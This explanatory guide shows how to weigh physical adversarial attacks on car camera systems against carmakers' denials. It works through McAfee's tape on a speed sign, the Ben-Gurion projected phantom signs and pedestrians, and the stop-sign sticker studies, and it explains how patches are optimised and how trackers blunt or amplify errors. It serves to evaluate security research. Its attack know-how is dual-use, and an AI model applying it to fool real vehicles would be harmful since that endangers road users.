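# How to weigh academic attack demonstrations against vendor claims of deployed defenses

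## Why a laboratory attack and a company's denial can both be true

Driver assistance functions warn the driver, or steer, brake or accelerate, while the driver remains responsible for the car. Many rely on a camera behind the windshield and machine-learning software that finds lane lines, vehicles and traffic signs in its images. Since about 2017, security researchers have shown that an outsider can deliberately make such software misread a scene with a sticker, a projected image or, in one well-known case, a strip of tape on a speed-limit sign. The companies selling these systems have replied that their cars are safe, that they have since fixed the problem, or that they never meant the system to work unsupervised.

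In such a dispute, both statements are often accurate, because the company is talking about something other than what the researchers tested. A regulator or fleet buyer judging the dispute therefore does not have to assume that one side is wrong. Knowing what happens between a camera image and a car's movement helps explain how both can be right.

### From camera image to driver

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera delivers a stream of still images, or frames, and the software has very little time to process each one. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) gives the timings for small research cars that follow a track at walking pace. The camera takes 30 frames a second, the recognition model has 33 milliseconds per frame, and no more than 100 milliseconds may pass between the image and the motor command. A single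 frame also matters only for an instant in a commercial car, though such a car does far more than follow a track.

The first piece of software, the detector, works on each frame separately and draws a labeled box around any stop sign it finds. A tracker then links these detections over time, so that one missed frame does not erase the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, describe the usual rule: the tracker accepts an object after a set number of detections in a row and drops it after a set number of misses in a row. Apollo, a driving-software platform from the Chinese company Baidu, uses four detections and six misses. Another published setting drops the object only after 40 misses. With that setting, one detection in every 40 frames is enough to keep a sign the tracker has already accepted, so an attack could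 succeed in 97.5% of frames without affecting any later stage of the driving software.

Planning software then decides what the car should do (stop at the line), and control software turns the decision into braking. At 30 miles per hour, the car in that study needed about 15 meters to stop, so it could not stop in time if the software first registered the sign at 10 meters. The detector's output just before the braking point therefore matters much more than its output from far away or right beside the sign.

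In many cars, sign recognition only displays a symbol on the dashboard, and the driver decides how to respond. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, tells consumers that every vehicle now on sale there needs the driver's full attention at all times. But NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a summary of findings by the federal agency that investigates crashes, reports that drivers using partial automation can disengage from driving for extended periods. A driver may therefore correct a misread sign or fail to notice it.

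Some designs replace the chain with a single network that turns images directly into steering and speed. In their 2022 survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Shen, Wang and colleagues still regarded these end-to-end designs as demonstrations. They can also be attacked, and the method in *UniAda* (2026) shifted the steering output of such networks by an average of 3.54 degrees on real-world video. These systems have no separate tracker or planner to examine, so an evaluator has to judge them by their driving.

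### How the attacks work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), adds that the change is often so small that people still recognize the original. Attackers usually find the change by optimization. They calculate how the model's error would respond to a change in each pixel, shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeat.

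An attacker can't alter every pixel of a street scene, so physical attacks confine the alteration to a sticker or poster, called an adversarial patch. The patch can be garish because it only has to fool the model. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) explains that designers typically start with random noise and refine it step by step. The pattern must also work when printed and viewed from different distances, at oblique angles and in different light, so designers optimize it over many simulated views at once.

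An attack is easiest to build with full knowledge of the target model, which makes it a white-box attack. A black-box attack is built without that knowledge. Carmakers do not publish their recognition software, so academics generally build the attack on a publicly available research model and then try it on the product. If it works there too, the attack has transferred. Nearly all the attacks reviewed in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) needed no prior knowledge of the system. But transfer is not guaranteed, and success on a research model is weak evidence about any particular car.

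The attacker's goal also matters. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected, for example with a sticker on a stop sign. An appearing attack makes the system detect an object that is not there, for example with a poster that the software takes for a speed limit. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that three of the four car models they tested stored a sign, once detected, until the car had passed it, a design they call spatial memorization. Against such a car, a hiding attack must work at every moment when a detection could enter the memory, while an appearing attack has to work only once, so the same score can mean opposite things for the two.

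Suppose there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each. It would then have about a 0.1% chance (0.5 to the tenth power) of hiding the sign throughout, but a 99.9% chance of planting a false sign at least once. A report that the attack "worked in half of all frames" would fit both cases.

### Three levels of testing

A model-level test feeds images to the recognition model and counts its errors. A system-level test runs the full software chain, usually with a simulated car on a simulated road, and checks whether the car does anything wrong. A vehicle-level test puts a real car on a road or track. (Shen and colleagues group the last two together as system-level evaluation.)

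Most published attacks have been tested only on the model. Of the works from 2017 to 2021 that Shen and colleagues surveyed, 90.5% included a model-level test, but only 25.4% included any test of the system or the vehicle. For camera-based object detection, the most heavily studied target, only 7.4% did. Cost explains some of this gap, since a fully equipped research vehicle was about $250,000, and a test track and safety precautions add to that. But it cannot explain all of it, because every surveyed work on attacks against drones tested the whole system.

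Wang and Luo's group showed how much the level matters by running stop-sign attacks from earlier papers through a full chain. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from 45 meters down to 4, measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of road, and fed those rates into a driving simulator. The best attack had a 71% success rate at the model level, but in the simulator none of the attacks made the car overrun the line at speeds where it stopped properly for an ordinary sign.

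The distance figures in Wang and colleagues' stop-sign study show why. One attack succeeded in 53% of frames overall, but the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 meters, just before the car had to brake. The 71% figure is less reliable than it looks because it is an average over nine stretches of road, and in the five farthest, the detector it was measured on never found the unaltered sign either. Calculated the same way, the "attack success" rate for a sign with no sticker would be about 66%.

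That result does not show that the software is safe. When the same researchers redesigned the patches around the car's braking distance, the simulated car ran the stop sign in roughly 70% of runs on average. The earlier patches had failed because their designers had tried to fool the detector without considering how the car drives. In *SoK*, a later survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) state the general rule: "Component-level success does not guarantee system-level harm".

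### Three questions in one dispute

Public arguments about these attacks tend to run together three questions that need separate answers:

- The model question: does the attack fool some recognition model?
- The product question: does it fool this product in its fielded version, meaning the exact hardware and software now in customers' hands, including old versions still in use?
- The harm question: does it cause harm on the road?

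A model-level test can show only whether an attack fools the model. A system-level test is closer to real driving, but when researchers assemble the system from public parts, as Wang and Luo's group did, they are not testing the system in any actual car. A vehicle-level test can show whether the attack works on the product, but only for the version tested. None of these tests is enough to show whether the attack would cause harm, because that also depends on whether anyone would mount it, how many cars would pass it, and what their drivers would do.

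In a hypothetical case, a university team uses a research model to design a patch, then sticks the patch on a stop sign. The model misses the sign in 85% of video frames, and the team announces that a sticker can make cars miss stop signs. A carmaker prints the same patch and drives past it on a test track, 30 times with each of the two hardware and software configurations its customers own. The dashboard shows the stop sign on all 60 passes, and the carmaker announces that its vehicles are not affected.

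The answer to the model question is yes. The answer to the product question is no for this patch and this maker's cars, as far as 60 passes can show. The answer to the harm question is unknown, because nobody has tested other makers' cars, which use the same junctions, or measured whether a driver who got no stop-sign symbol would have stopped anyway. Neither side has said anything false about its own test. But the word "cars" in the team's announcement covers products the team never tested, and a reader would be wrong to take "not affected" to mean that the researchers made a mistake.

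An attack that scores poorly on research models can still work against a product. In Wang and colleagues' tests of cars on sale, an attack with a transfer rate below 20% between research models hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs.

There is often too little data to tell whether an attack has caused harm outside the laboratory. The NTSB complains that federal regulators have set no requirements for recording what automated control systems were doing, so crash data is inconsistent from one manufacturer to the next. An absence of known crashes from adversarial patches is some evidence that such crashes are rare, but it would be stronger evidence if investigators could routinely tell what the camera software had detected. NIST separates demonstrations by researchers from attacks in the wild, and its examples of attacks in the wild come from other fields. One example is an analysis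 of a commercial detector for phishing websites, which found that attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images instead of using the optimization methods in the academic literature.

### What each side has to gain

Striking successes are the easiest results for researchers to publish. A new attack needs only one weakness, while a new defense has to withstand attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) found that surveys across AI security cited on average 2.15 attack papers for every defense paper, though the ratio varied widely between surveys. Shen and colleagues counted about six attack papers for every defense paper in the driving literature up to 2021. A workshop report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), raised a related concern that the field concentrates on a few attack types which "may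 not represent plausible real-world attack scenarios".

University press offices can also make a laboratory result sound like a finding about products. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) presented work on striped patterns that upset distance estimates. The headline mentions vehicles and robots, but the finding in the text is about the algorithms and AI models that estimate distance, and the text qualifies the possible collision with "could" and "potentially". Every sentence may be correct, but a hurried reader will still think the announcement establishes whether products in use are vulnerable, which it does not.

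Companies benefit from reassuring the public because a known flaw can lead to lost sales, a recall or a lawsuit, and the cost is likely to be higher when they have no repair ready. They also have reason to keep their names out of published research. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, Wang and Xie's group listed five car models and said they had tested four, without saying which. One of the tested models missed the stop sign, but owners of the five models cannot tell whether it was theirs.

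None of this shows that a given claim is false. Carmakers want to reassure their customers whether or not their product is sound, so the wish to reassure is not evidence either way. The carmaker may also be the only party that knows which software versions are on the road. Attack researchers, too, publish results that make attacks look less threatening. In the tests of cars on sale, they reported that 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, research model and car had no effect at all. Either side's motives are a good reason to ask for its test conditions, but considering motives does not replace reading those conditions.

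## Write down exactly what each side claims

The first step is to rewrite each side's claim so that it could be shown to be false. Most people learn from headlines that researchers have fooled a car and that the manufacturer says there is nothing to worry about. Neither claim can be tested as worded.

For the researchers' claim, six entries are enough:

- **Target:** the product or model they attacked.
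- **Version:** its hardware and software.
- **Conditions:** the place, speed and light, and anything the driver had to do.
- **Effect:** what the system displayed or did.
- **Rate:** how many trials succeeded out of how many, and what counted as a trial.
- **Consequence:** what the researchers say would follow on a real road.

The company's press statement in reply usually mixes facts with definitions and promises, so it helps to split it into single claims and label each one. A claim is testable if some observation could show it to be wrong. It redefines the problem if it changes what counts as an attack or a fault without disputing what the researchers observed.

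Two disputes with Mobileye show how much you can learn by writing down exactly what each side claims. Mobileye, an Israeli company then owned by Intel, makes cameras that many carmakers use.

### McAfee's strip of tape

On February 19, 2020, the security company McAfee published the results of 18 months of work in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles*. (ADAS stands for "advanced driver assistance systems".) The team started in the laboratory with a research model that read signs through a webcam, and designed stickers that made the model mistake a stop sign for an "added lane" sign. Cars of the time did not act on stop signs, so the team switched to speed limit signs and got the model to read a 35 mph sign as 45. The model still read the sign correctly when the stickers were in random places, so the placement mattered.

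The team then tested the stickers with two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had Tesla's Hardware Pack 1, which used a Mobileye camera with the EyeQ3 chip. With four stickers on the 35 mph sign, the Model X displayed 85. It kept displaying 85 as the team reduced the stickers to a single piece of black electrical tape, about 2 inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

The tape that made the news came from the team's trial and error on the car, not from optimization on a research model. It is good evidence of a flaw in that camera, but weak evidence that laboratory attacks transfer to products. The result with four stickers is more relevant to whether they transfer.

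Tesla's cruise control, TACC, connected the misreading to the car's speed. TACC holds a set speed and slows down for traffic ahead, and a related feature, Speed Assist, let the driver adopt the speed limit the camera had read. McAfee found that the trick seemed to work only with the first implementation of TACC, and only when the driver double-tapped the lever to engage it. The car then accelerated on its own, but toward a speed the driver had just accepted without checking.

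McAfee also published a matrix of its tests, and The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* gives the main figures. The team tested the Model X 125 times over four days with various arrangements of stickers. It used the tape alone in 43 tests, and the camera read 85 in 25 of those 43 (58%). A McAfee spokesperson told The Register that the misreading was not fully reliable "while the vehicle is in motion", so each test was presumably one drive toward the sign.

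McAfee's post also contains an easily misunderstood figure, "100% of the time", which describes what the cruise control did after the camera had misread the sign. The chance that a passing car ends up with the wrong set speed is 58% multiplied by the chance that its driver double-taps the lever at that point. If one driver in a hundred did so (an invented figure), about 0.6% of passes would end with the wrong set speed.

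| Entry | What McAfee tested | Looser version in the press |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Tesla Model S and Model X, both from 2016 | "A Tesla" |
| Version | Hardware Pack 1, EyeQ3 camera, first implementation of TACC | Often only in the body of the article |
| Conditions | 2 inches of tape on the 3 of a 35 mph sign; driver double-taps the lever | Tape on a sign |
| Effect | Display shows 85; cruise control accelerates toward 85 until the driver brakes | The car speeds up by 50 mph |
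| Rate | 25 of 43 tests with the tape alone, on the Model X | Usually none |
| Consequence | "Highly academic at this time" | A life-threatening weakness |

The "50 mph" in the right-hand column is the difference between the true speed limit and the false limit of 85 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that both cars sped up by that amount in testing, but McAfee's driver braked well before the car reached 85. According to Stumpf's *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (2020), the car in the video was rolling slowly when the driver engaged TACC, and the test ended at 50 mph.

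Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's research team, told Bloomberg it was "quite improbable" that anyone would see the attack in the wild before truly autonomous cars arrived (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). So the two sides disagreed less about the immediate danger than the headlines suggested.

### Mobileye's reply, claim by claim

Mobileye answered through a spokesperson, and news outlets quoted different parts of the statement. Beene quotes one sentence, about future autonomous vehicles, and paraphrases the rest. According to MIT Technology Review, the company suggested that the sign would fool even a human into reading 85. The fullest text is in CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding*, where Mobileye says only that the changes "can confuse a human eye", a weaker claim that is much easier to defend. A rebuttal of the stronger version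 would address a journalist's paraphrase rather than Mobileye's own words.

The best-known part of the reply, that newer versions cope, comes from McAfee rather than from that text. McAfee was describing what Mobileye said after receiving the findings on October 3, 2019. (Tesla had received them on September 27.) McAfee also wrote that neither company had "expressed any current plans" to fix the existing platform, which left owners the possibility of a later fix, but MIT Technology Review reported that Tesla said it would not fix that generation of hardware.

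The table below splits Mobileye's three published sentences into six claims and adds the one that McAfee reported.

| Mobileye's claim | Mark | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The altered sign "can confuse a human eye" | Testable | Show it to people for as long as a driver would see it, and ask for the speed limit |
| "Therefore we do not consider this an adversarial attack" | Redefines | Nothing; the camera reads 85 under any name |
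| Regulators determine the fonts on signs | Testable, but beside the point | The regulations; a standard font does not keep tape off a sign |
| Driver assistance focuses on "more challenging use cases" | Redefines | Nothing; this is a statement of priorities |
| The system supports human drivers and was not meant for autonomous driving | Testable in part | Design documents, and what carmakers connected the camera to |
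| Autonomous vehicles will also use maps and other data | Testable, but about other products | Tests of those vehicles |
| More recent versions handle these cases (as reported by McAfee) | Testable | The same tape on a named newer version, with control runs |

Mobileye's claim about the human eye is a factual one, and it is easy to check. McAfee's evidence on it is weak. The company says that many people who saw the sign did not realize it had been altered, but those people might have read either 35 or 85. Suppose a proper test found that one driver in ten reads 85. Mobileye's claim would then be true, but the camera would still make the mistake in 58% of tests.

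Drivers also judge whether a speed limit is plausible after reading it. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* points out that hardly any driver would try to reach 85 mph on a busy city street even if the sign were genuine, because nearly everyone would suspect a mistake. The Tesla in the test accelerated. So even if people and cameras misread the sign equally often, the results on the road would differ.

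Mobileye's point that the product only supports a driver is fair about its own design, but Tesla had connected the camera's reading to the cruise control. When one company supplies the camera and another decides what the car does with its output, both can describe their own part accurately without anyone taking responsibility for the combined system. Questions about the combined system have to go to the carmaker.

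The sentence about maps concerns autonomous vehicles, not driver assistance. Mobileye has since launched a camera-only speed-assistance product to meet European rules, with a classifier that infers the speed limit from the type of road when signs are missing. A function like that could in principle flag a sign reading 85 on a city street, but a buyer would still need to ask whether it overrides a sign the camera has already read.

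### "Newer versions cope", and the cars already sold

This is the Mobileye reply most worth testing, because it is specific to the product and would matter a great deal if true. The only published support in the dispute comes from McAfee, whose team got access to a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera. They reported that the car did not appear to be susceptible, but added that "our testing was very limited". Even without that caveat, a few failed attacks would be weak evidence that the vulnerability is fixed.

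As McAfee reports it, the claim includes neither a version nor a test. Someone could check it if it read like this: "With this chip and software release, the car displays 35 on all N passes by a 35 mph sign carrying McAfee's tape, by day and by night, and also displays 35 for the plain sign." The plain sign matters as a control because a car that cannot read speed limit signs would also never show 85. McAfee noted that the newest Teslas, which no longer used Mobileye cameras, did not appear to recognize traffic signs at all.

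Outsiders may find it hard to publish a check of this kind. Mobileye now invites researchers to report vulnerabilities but, according to its security page, "does not allow public disclosure of any identified vulnerabilities". A researcher who found a failure and followed that policy could not make it public. The absence of published failures in newer versions is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the policy let researchers publish after a delay.

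Even if a claim about newer versions is accurate, older versions still in use may remain vulnerable. Stumpf estimated in 2020 that about 50,000 Teslas, built between September 2014 and October 2016, were vulnerable to this exact trick. Their owners could not easily upgrade them because the later hardware was so different. Those cars are now at least ten years old, so fewer will still be in use. A fleet manager can check whether a particular car is affected by looking up its build date and hardware.

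Other makes are harder to judge because Stumpf knew of no similar test on the cars from Audi, Mazda, Nissan and others that also used the EyeQ3. He put the total at up to 5.7 million vehicles. The Register wrote that EyeQ3 was in more than 40 million, but McAfee had used that number for Mobileye cameras in general.

Stumpf's own figure of 5.7 million EyeQ3 cars is also shaky. He subtracted the 3 million vehicles that Mobileye had on the road in 2014 from a total of 8.7 million chips shipped by 2018. If 40 million vehicles had Mobileye cameras by early 2020, the company would have had to add more than 31 million in about two years. Perhaps the 8.7 million was a single year's shipments. Either way, the true number of EyeQ3 cars could well be higher. The figure also counts all cars that contain the chip, so it doesn't show how many would misread the tape, or how many would do more than display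 the wrong number.

### Phantom signs, people and lanes

McAfee altered a real sign, whereas Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel worked on appearing attacks. They used what they call phantoms, which are depthless images, projected or shown on a screen, that a car's software treats as real objects.

Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues began with the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on device with a camera behind the windshield and a small display for the driver. It can warn but cannot steer or brake, which places it at Level 0 on the industry's 0-to-5 automation scale. Some coverage wrongly put it at Level 2, which would mean it could steer and control speed. In *MobilBye* (2019), they projected speed-limit signs onto a white screen and drove a Renault Captur with the device toward the screen at about 25 km/h, changing one property of the sign at a time.

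The device accepted every wrong color the researchers tried, including a black-and-white sign, but rejected all seven wrong shapes, among them a triangle, a star and an arrow. It missed signs less than 16 centimeters across. It recognized signs shown for 100 milliseconds, or about three frames for a camera taking 30 frames a second, but missed shorter flashes. The researchers made 20 drives for every hour of the day and counted a drive as a success if the device recognized the projected sign. The attack could work at any hour but worked best in the evening and at night.

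They also projected 21 unusual speed values to see whether the device would ignore them, and concluded that it did not. Their results are more mixed. The device gave no reading for 15 of the values and correctly read a limit of 5. It misread the other five as more plausible limits, which a driver might believe: 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110.

For a more realistic demonstration, the team mounted the projector on a drone and cast a sign onto a building beside a street with a 30 km/h limit. The display in the passing car showed 90.

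The next target was a Tesla Model X with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that could brake and steer. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Phantom of the ADAS*. Paganini (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, reproduces a text from the researchers describing the first results, on the hardware generation called HW 2.5. The car slowed from 18 to 14 mph in response to a projected person, and it followed projected lane lines across the yellow line toward oncoming traffic. Later in 2020 the team inserted a stop sign into a video advertisement, and a Model X with the newer HW 3 stopped in the road.

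Published display times for the Tesla differ. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a *Wired* article reposted by the university's security group, Cyber@BGU, reports that 0.42 seconds would "reliably" trick the Tesla and an eighth of a second would fool the Mobileye device. The researchers' own web page says at the top that the Tesla stopped for a sign lasting 125 milliseconds, an eighth of a second. Both could be right if the short flash worked at least once and the longer one nearly always did, but those are separate claims and belong on separate lines.

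| Entry | Mobileye 630 PRO | Tesla Model X |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Add-on device in a Renault Captur | HW 2.5 (person, lanes); HW 3 (stop sign in an advertisement) |
| Conditions | Projector and white screen, car at about 25 km/h; also a drone beside a city street | Projector at night; TV-sized screen on a small road |
| Effect | Wrong speed limit on the display | Slows for a projected person, crosses the yellow line, stops for a false sign |
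| Display time | 100 ms in the 2019 tests, 125 ms in the 2020 report | 0.42 seconds for a reliable effect |
| Rate | 20 drives for each hour of the day; one published drone demonstration | Video clips of the braking and steering, with no count of runs |
| Consequence | A driver may believe a false limit | Sudden braking or a swerve, unless the driver intervenes |

The researchers' wording goes further than these entries. They describe a remote attack by drone or hacked billboard. *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article reposted by Cyber@BGU, explains that an assistant held the projector in the Tesla tests because of drone laws. The researchers also used their own screen rather than hacking a billboard. They wrote of a weakness in "semi/fully autonomous" cars, but they tested one driver-assistance system and one warning device. Charlie Miller, then the lead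 autonomous-vehicle security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, objected that most truly autonomous cars carry laser sensors that a flat image would not fool. His objection limits the researchers' broad claim but doesn't affect what they observed in the Tesla.

### What the companies said about phantoms

Mobileye's position became public through a journalist who joined a conference call with senior Mobileye executives in 2019 for Ars Technica's *Signs from above*. The executives did not accept the word "spoofing", which they reserved for inputs that a person would not be expected to recognize as an attack. The article adds, in the journalist's own words, that the company saw no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw and nothing of interest.

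Months later, Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* printed nearly the same words in quotation marks, as what the researchers said Mobileye had told them. Mobileye may have used the phrase both times, or a reporter's summary may have turned into a quotation. Without a letter or a recording, it is safer to record the sentence as a reported position and not to base an argument on its exact wording.

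| Reply | Mark | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobileye: this is not spoofing, because a person would recognize the fake | Redefines | Nothing, although people's ability to notice a brief flash is testable |
| Mobileye: there is no exploit, vulnerability or flaw | Redefines | Nothing; Mobileye accepts that the device read the sign |
| Mobileye: this level of recognition would also do for semi-autonomous cars, with inputs such as GPS as a check | Testable | A projected sign in front of a named car that has such a check |
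| Tesla: no comment, because the researchers had modified the car | Testable | The same phantoms in front of an unmodified car |
| Tesla: Autopilot is only for a fully attentive driver | Testable in part | Evidence of how drivers behave |

Mobileye's two definitions of an attack are odd when combined. In 2019 it did not count a projected sign because a person would see through it, and in 2020 it did not count the tape because it could confuse a person too. Together, the definitions cover only alterations that people neither see through nor fall for. Researchers do study such attacks, but the combined definition excludes the simple tricks that a vandal is most likely to try. A sign that flashes for 100 milliseconds might still qualify because, as Ars Technica notes, many people would never see it.

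Tesla's objection about modifications was partly sound. The researchers had used an experimental stop-sign function that Tesla had not released. They told Threatpost that they left the stop-sign demonstration out of their paper for that reason, and that they did nothing to influence the car's braking for a projected person or its steering along false lanes. By their account, Tesla had a good reason to dismiss one result and used it to avoid commenting on all of them. Anyone relying on the later stop-sign result with HW 3 should check whether customers' cars had that function at the time.

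### Is a system that reads a projected sign working as designed?

Mobileye's reply is stronger than "nothing of interest" suggests. A sign reader has to recognize real signs that are faded, dirty or badly lit, and some that are electronic panels, which glow much as a projection does. Software strict enough to reject everything unusual would also miss real signs, probably far more often than anyone projects a fake one.

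The argument is even stronger for people in the road. Nassi's group thinks Tesla probably follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes for something that looks like a person even if its other sensors detect nothing. Nassi warned that a car that ignored every object its other sensors hadn't confirmed would probably have some accidents. It is hard to call slowing by 4 mph for a human shape a malfunction. Ars Technica's writer thought the Tesla had mostly responded reasonably, and noted that when the car followed the false lanes, the owner braked and took over, as Tesla tells drivers to do.

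The researchers agree that phantoms "are definitely not bugs", meaning coding errors that a programmer could patch. They blame the way developers train the models, using real objects but no fakes. So neither side disputes that the software did what its developers built it to do. The two sides disagree about whether developers should build it that way, and another test of the same device would not settle that.

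The appeal to caution works for some phantoms but not others. Braking for a doubtful pedestrian is cautious, but accepting a doubtful rise in the speed limit from 30 to 90 km/h, or following doubtful lane lines across a yellow line, is the opposite. A designer who put safety first would let the system accept a lower limit at once and require more evidence for a much higher one. The description "it saw a sign and read it" also doesn't fit a device that turns 180 into 110.

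How much a wrong reading matters depends on what it controls. The 630 PRO shows the reading as a number on a small display, so Mobileye could reasonably say that an error would do little harm. But the executives on the call also defended the same level of recognition for cars that act on the readings, provided that something like GPS caught the errors. McAfee's test, published the following year, used Teslas with a different Mobileye camera whose readings did reach the cruise control. Any other information the cars used did not stop them from accelerating toward 85.

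A testable vendor reply would name the car, its second source of information, and what the car does when that source disagrees with the camera. For example, a vendor might write, "In this model, a projected sign can change the number on the display but not the set speed, because the car compares each new limit with its map and keeps the lower one." A tester with a projector and a closed road could test that claim in an afternoon. Mobileye's published replies to McAfee and to Nassi's group were not that specific.

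## Find out whether a model, a software chain or a whole vehicle was tested

Once both claims are written down, the next step is to check the target entry for what received the camera's images. A demonstration video can mislead on this point. A team may mount a camera on a car and drive past a sign on a real road, but if the images only go to a recognition model on a laptop, the test is still model-level, because nothing in the car could react to a mistake.

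The difference matters because an error in single frames can disappear before it reaches the brakes. It can also get worse on the way.

### How errors fade in the tracker

A car traveling at 30 mph with a camera that records 30 frames a second moves about 45 centimeters between frames. If it has to start braking 15 meters before a stop sign, the 20 meters before that point give the software 45 frames, or 1.5 seconds. This example assumes that an attack hides the sign in a fixed share of those frames, and that each frame is independent of the others.

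In the first case, the tracker has already registered the sign from farther away, so the attack must cause a long enough unbroken run of misses to make the software drop it. The table gives the chance of at least one such run within the 45 frames.

| Share of frames in which the attack hides the sign | Tracker drops the sign after 6 misses | Tracker drops the sign after 40 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | Practically zero |
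| 90% | Over 99.9% | 2% |
| 98% | Over 99.9% | 49% |

A tracker that waits for 60 misses can't drop the sign within 45 frames at all, even if the attack hides it in every one. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, used that setting and estimated that an attack that only hides objects would need to succeed in more than 98% of frames to have any effect. (Against spatial memorization, no run of misses is long enough once the car has stored the sign.)

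Now suppose the tracker has not yet accepted the sign and needs four detections in a row before it will. If the attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, the chance of four detections in a row is only about 0.4%, so the car almost certainly never registers the sign. If the attack hides it in only half the frames, the chance rises to 79%. Against a tracker that drops a sign only after 40 misses, the 90% attack therefore nearly always works if it starts before the tracker accepts the sign, but almost never works if it starts afterward.

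Real errors are not independent. Neighboring frames look alike, so misses tend to cluster, and long runs are more likely than the table suggests. An average misdetection rate doesn't show this clustering, so it helps to ask the researchers for the frame-by-frame record, or at least for the longest run of misses and the distance at which it occurred.

### How errors grow

The tracker's memory can also help an attacker. A tracker estimates each object's position and speed, predicts where it will be in the next frame, and matches the next detection to that prediction. Jia and colleagues designed patches that erase the detector's box around a car and create a false box slightly to one side, close enough for the tracker to accept the match. The tracker then calculates that the car is moving sideways. When the patch stops working, the real box is too far from the predicted position to match. For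 up to 60 frames, or two seconds, the tracker keeps following a car that is not there, and it needs six frames to accept the real car as a new object.

On 20 clips of recorded driving, the attack worked nearly every time when it fooled the model for three frames in a row. Attacks that only hid the car succeeded at most 25% of the time.

Recorded video can't show whether a car would have braked or crashed. The authors warn of a rear-end collision while the real car is missing, but it is missing for only 0.2 seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels less than 3 meters in that time. A false car that appears to cut in for two seconds seems more serious because it could trigger hard braking. A low success rate per frame is not reassuring if the attacker designed the patch with the tracker in mind.

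### The stop-sign argument of 2017 and 2018

The best-known early dispute over these attacks was largely about levels of testing, although both sides stayed close to the model.

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues published *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. It appeared slightly before the famous stickers, though its title reads like a reply to them. The researchers took photographs of stop signs, used optimization to alter the whole surface of each sign, and printed the results on A4 paper. They then photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 meters, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-size sign from a few meters away.

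At 0.5 meters, a research detector called YOLO found 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 meters, the figures were 28% and 27%. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints at that distance, so there were few detections left for an attack to prevent, which weakens the authors' conclusion that distance destroys the pattern. One pattern, designed against a different model, became stronger with distance. At 1.5 meters, YOLO found 7% of the prints with that pattern, compared with 30% of the unaltered ones.

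Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove toward it several times, with YOLO running in the car at two frames a second. In one drive, YOLO mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognized it in the rest. They argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames. That is plausible, but at this frame rate two wrong frames cover about a second of driving. YOLO's output also did not control the car. The experiments are fair evidence that the attacks of the time were fragile, but they don't support the paper's title, and Lu and colleagues themselves ask whether someone could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

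In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used photographs of a stop sign from many distances and angles to optimize black and white stickers. The stickers made one research model read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit from all 15 camera positions tested, between 5 and 40 feet away. A second model misread it as a speed limit of 80 from 12 of 15 positions.

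For a drive-by test, the team mounted a smartphone on a car, began recording about 250 feet from the sign, and drove toward it at up to 20 mph. They analyzed every tenth frame. The stickers produced the intended misreading in 84.8% of those frames on the first model and 87.5% on the second. In the control run, the first model read the plain sign correctly in every frame.

However, both models were classifiers, which choose a label for a picture that already shows little but the sign. The researchers cropped each picture by hand. When they cropped less exactly, the share of pictures misread as intended fell to an average of 70% on one model and 60% on the other. A car first has to detect the sign in the scene, and the paper did not cover detectors.

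Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's own photographs and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They gave no detection rates, saying the effects were so strong that significance testing was pointless.

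They had a good explanation. A detector draws its own box around the sign and never places it exactly, so the pattern appears at a slightly different position and size each time. But Eykholt's team had designed the stickers for other models, so the test showed only whether the attack transferred to detectors, not whether detectors resist stickers designed for them. The researchers who ran the test did not claim that detectors were immune, only that nobody had yet shown that they weren't.

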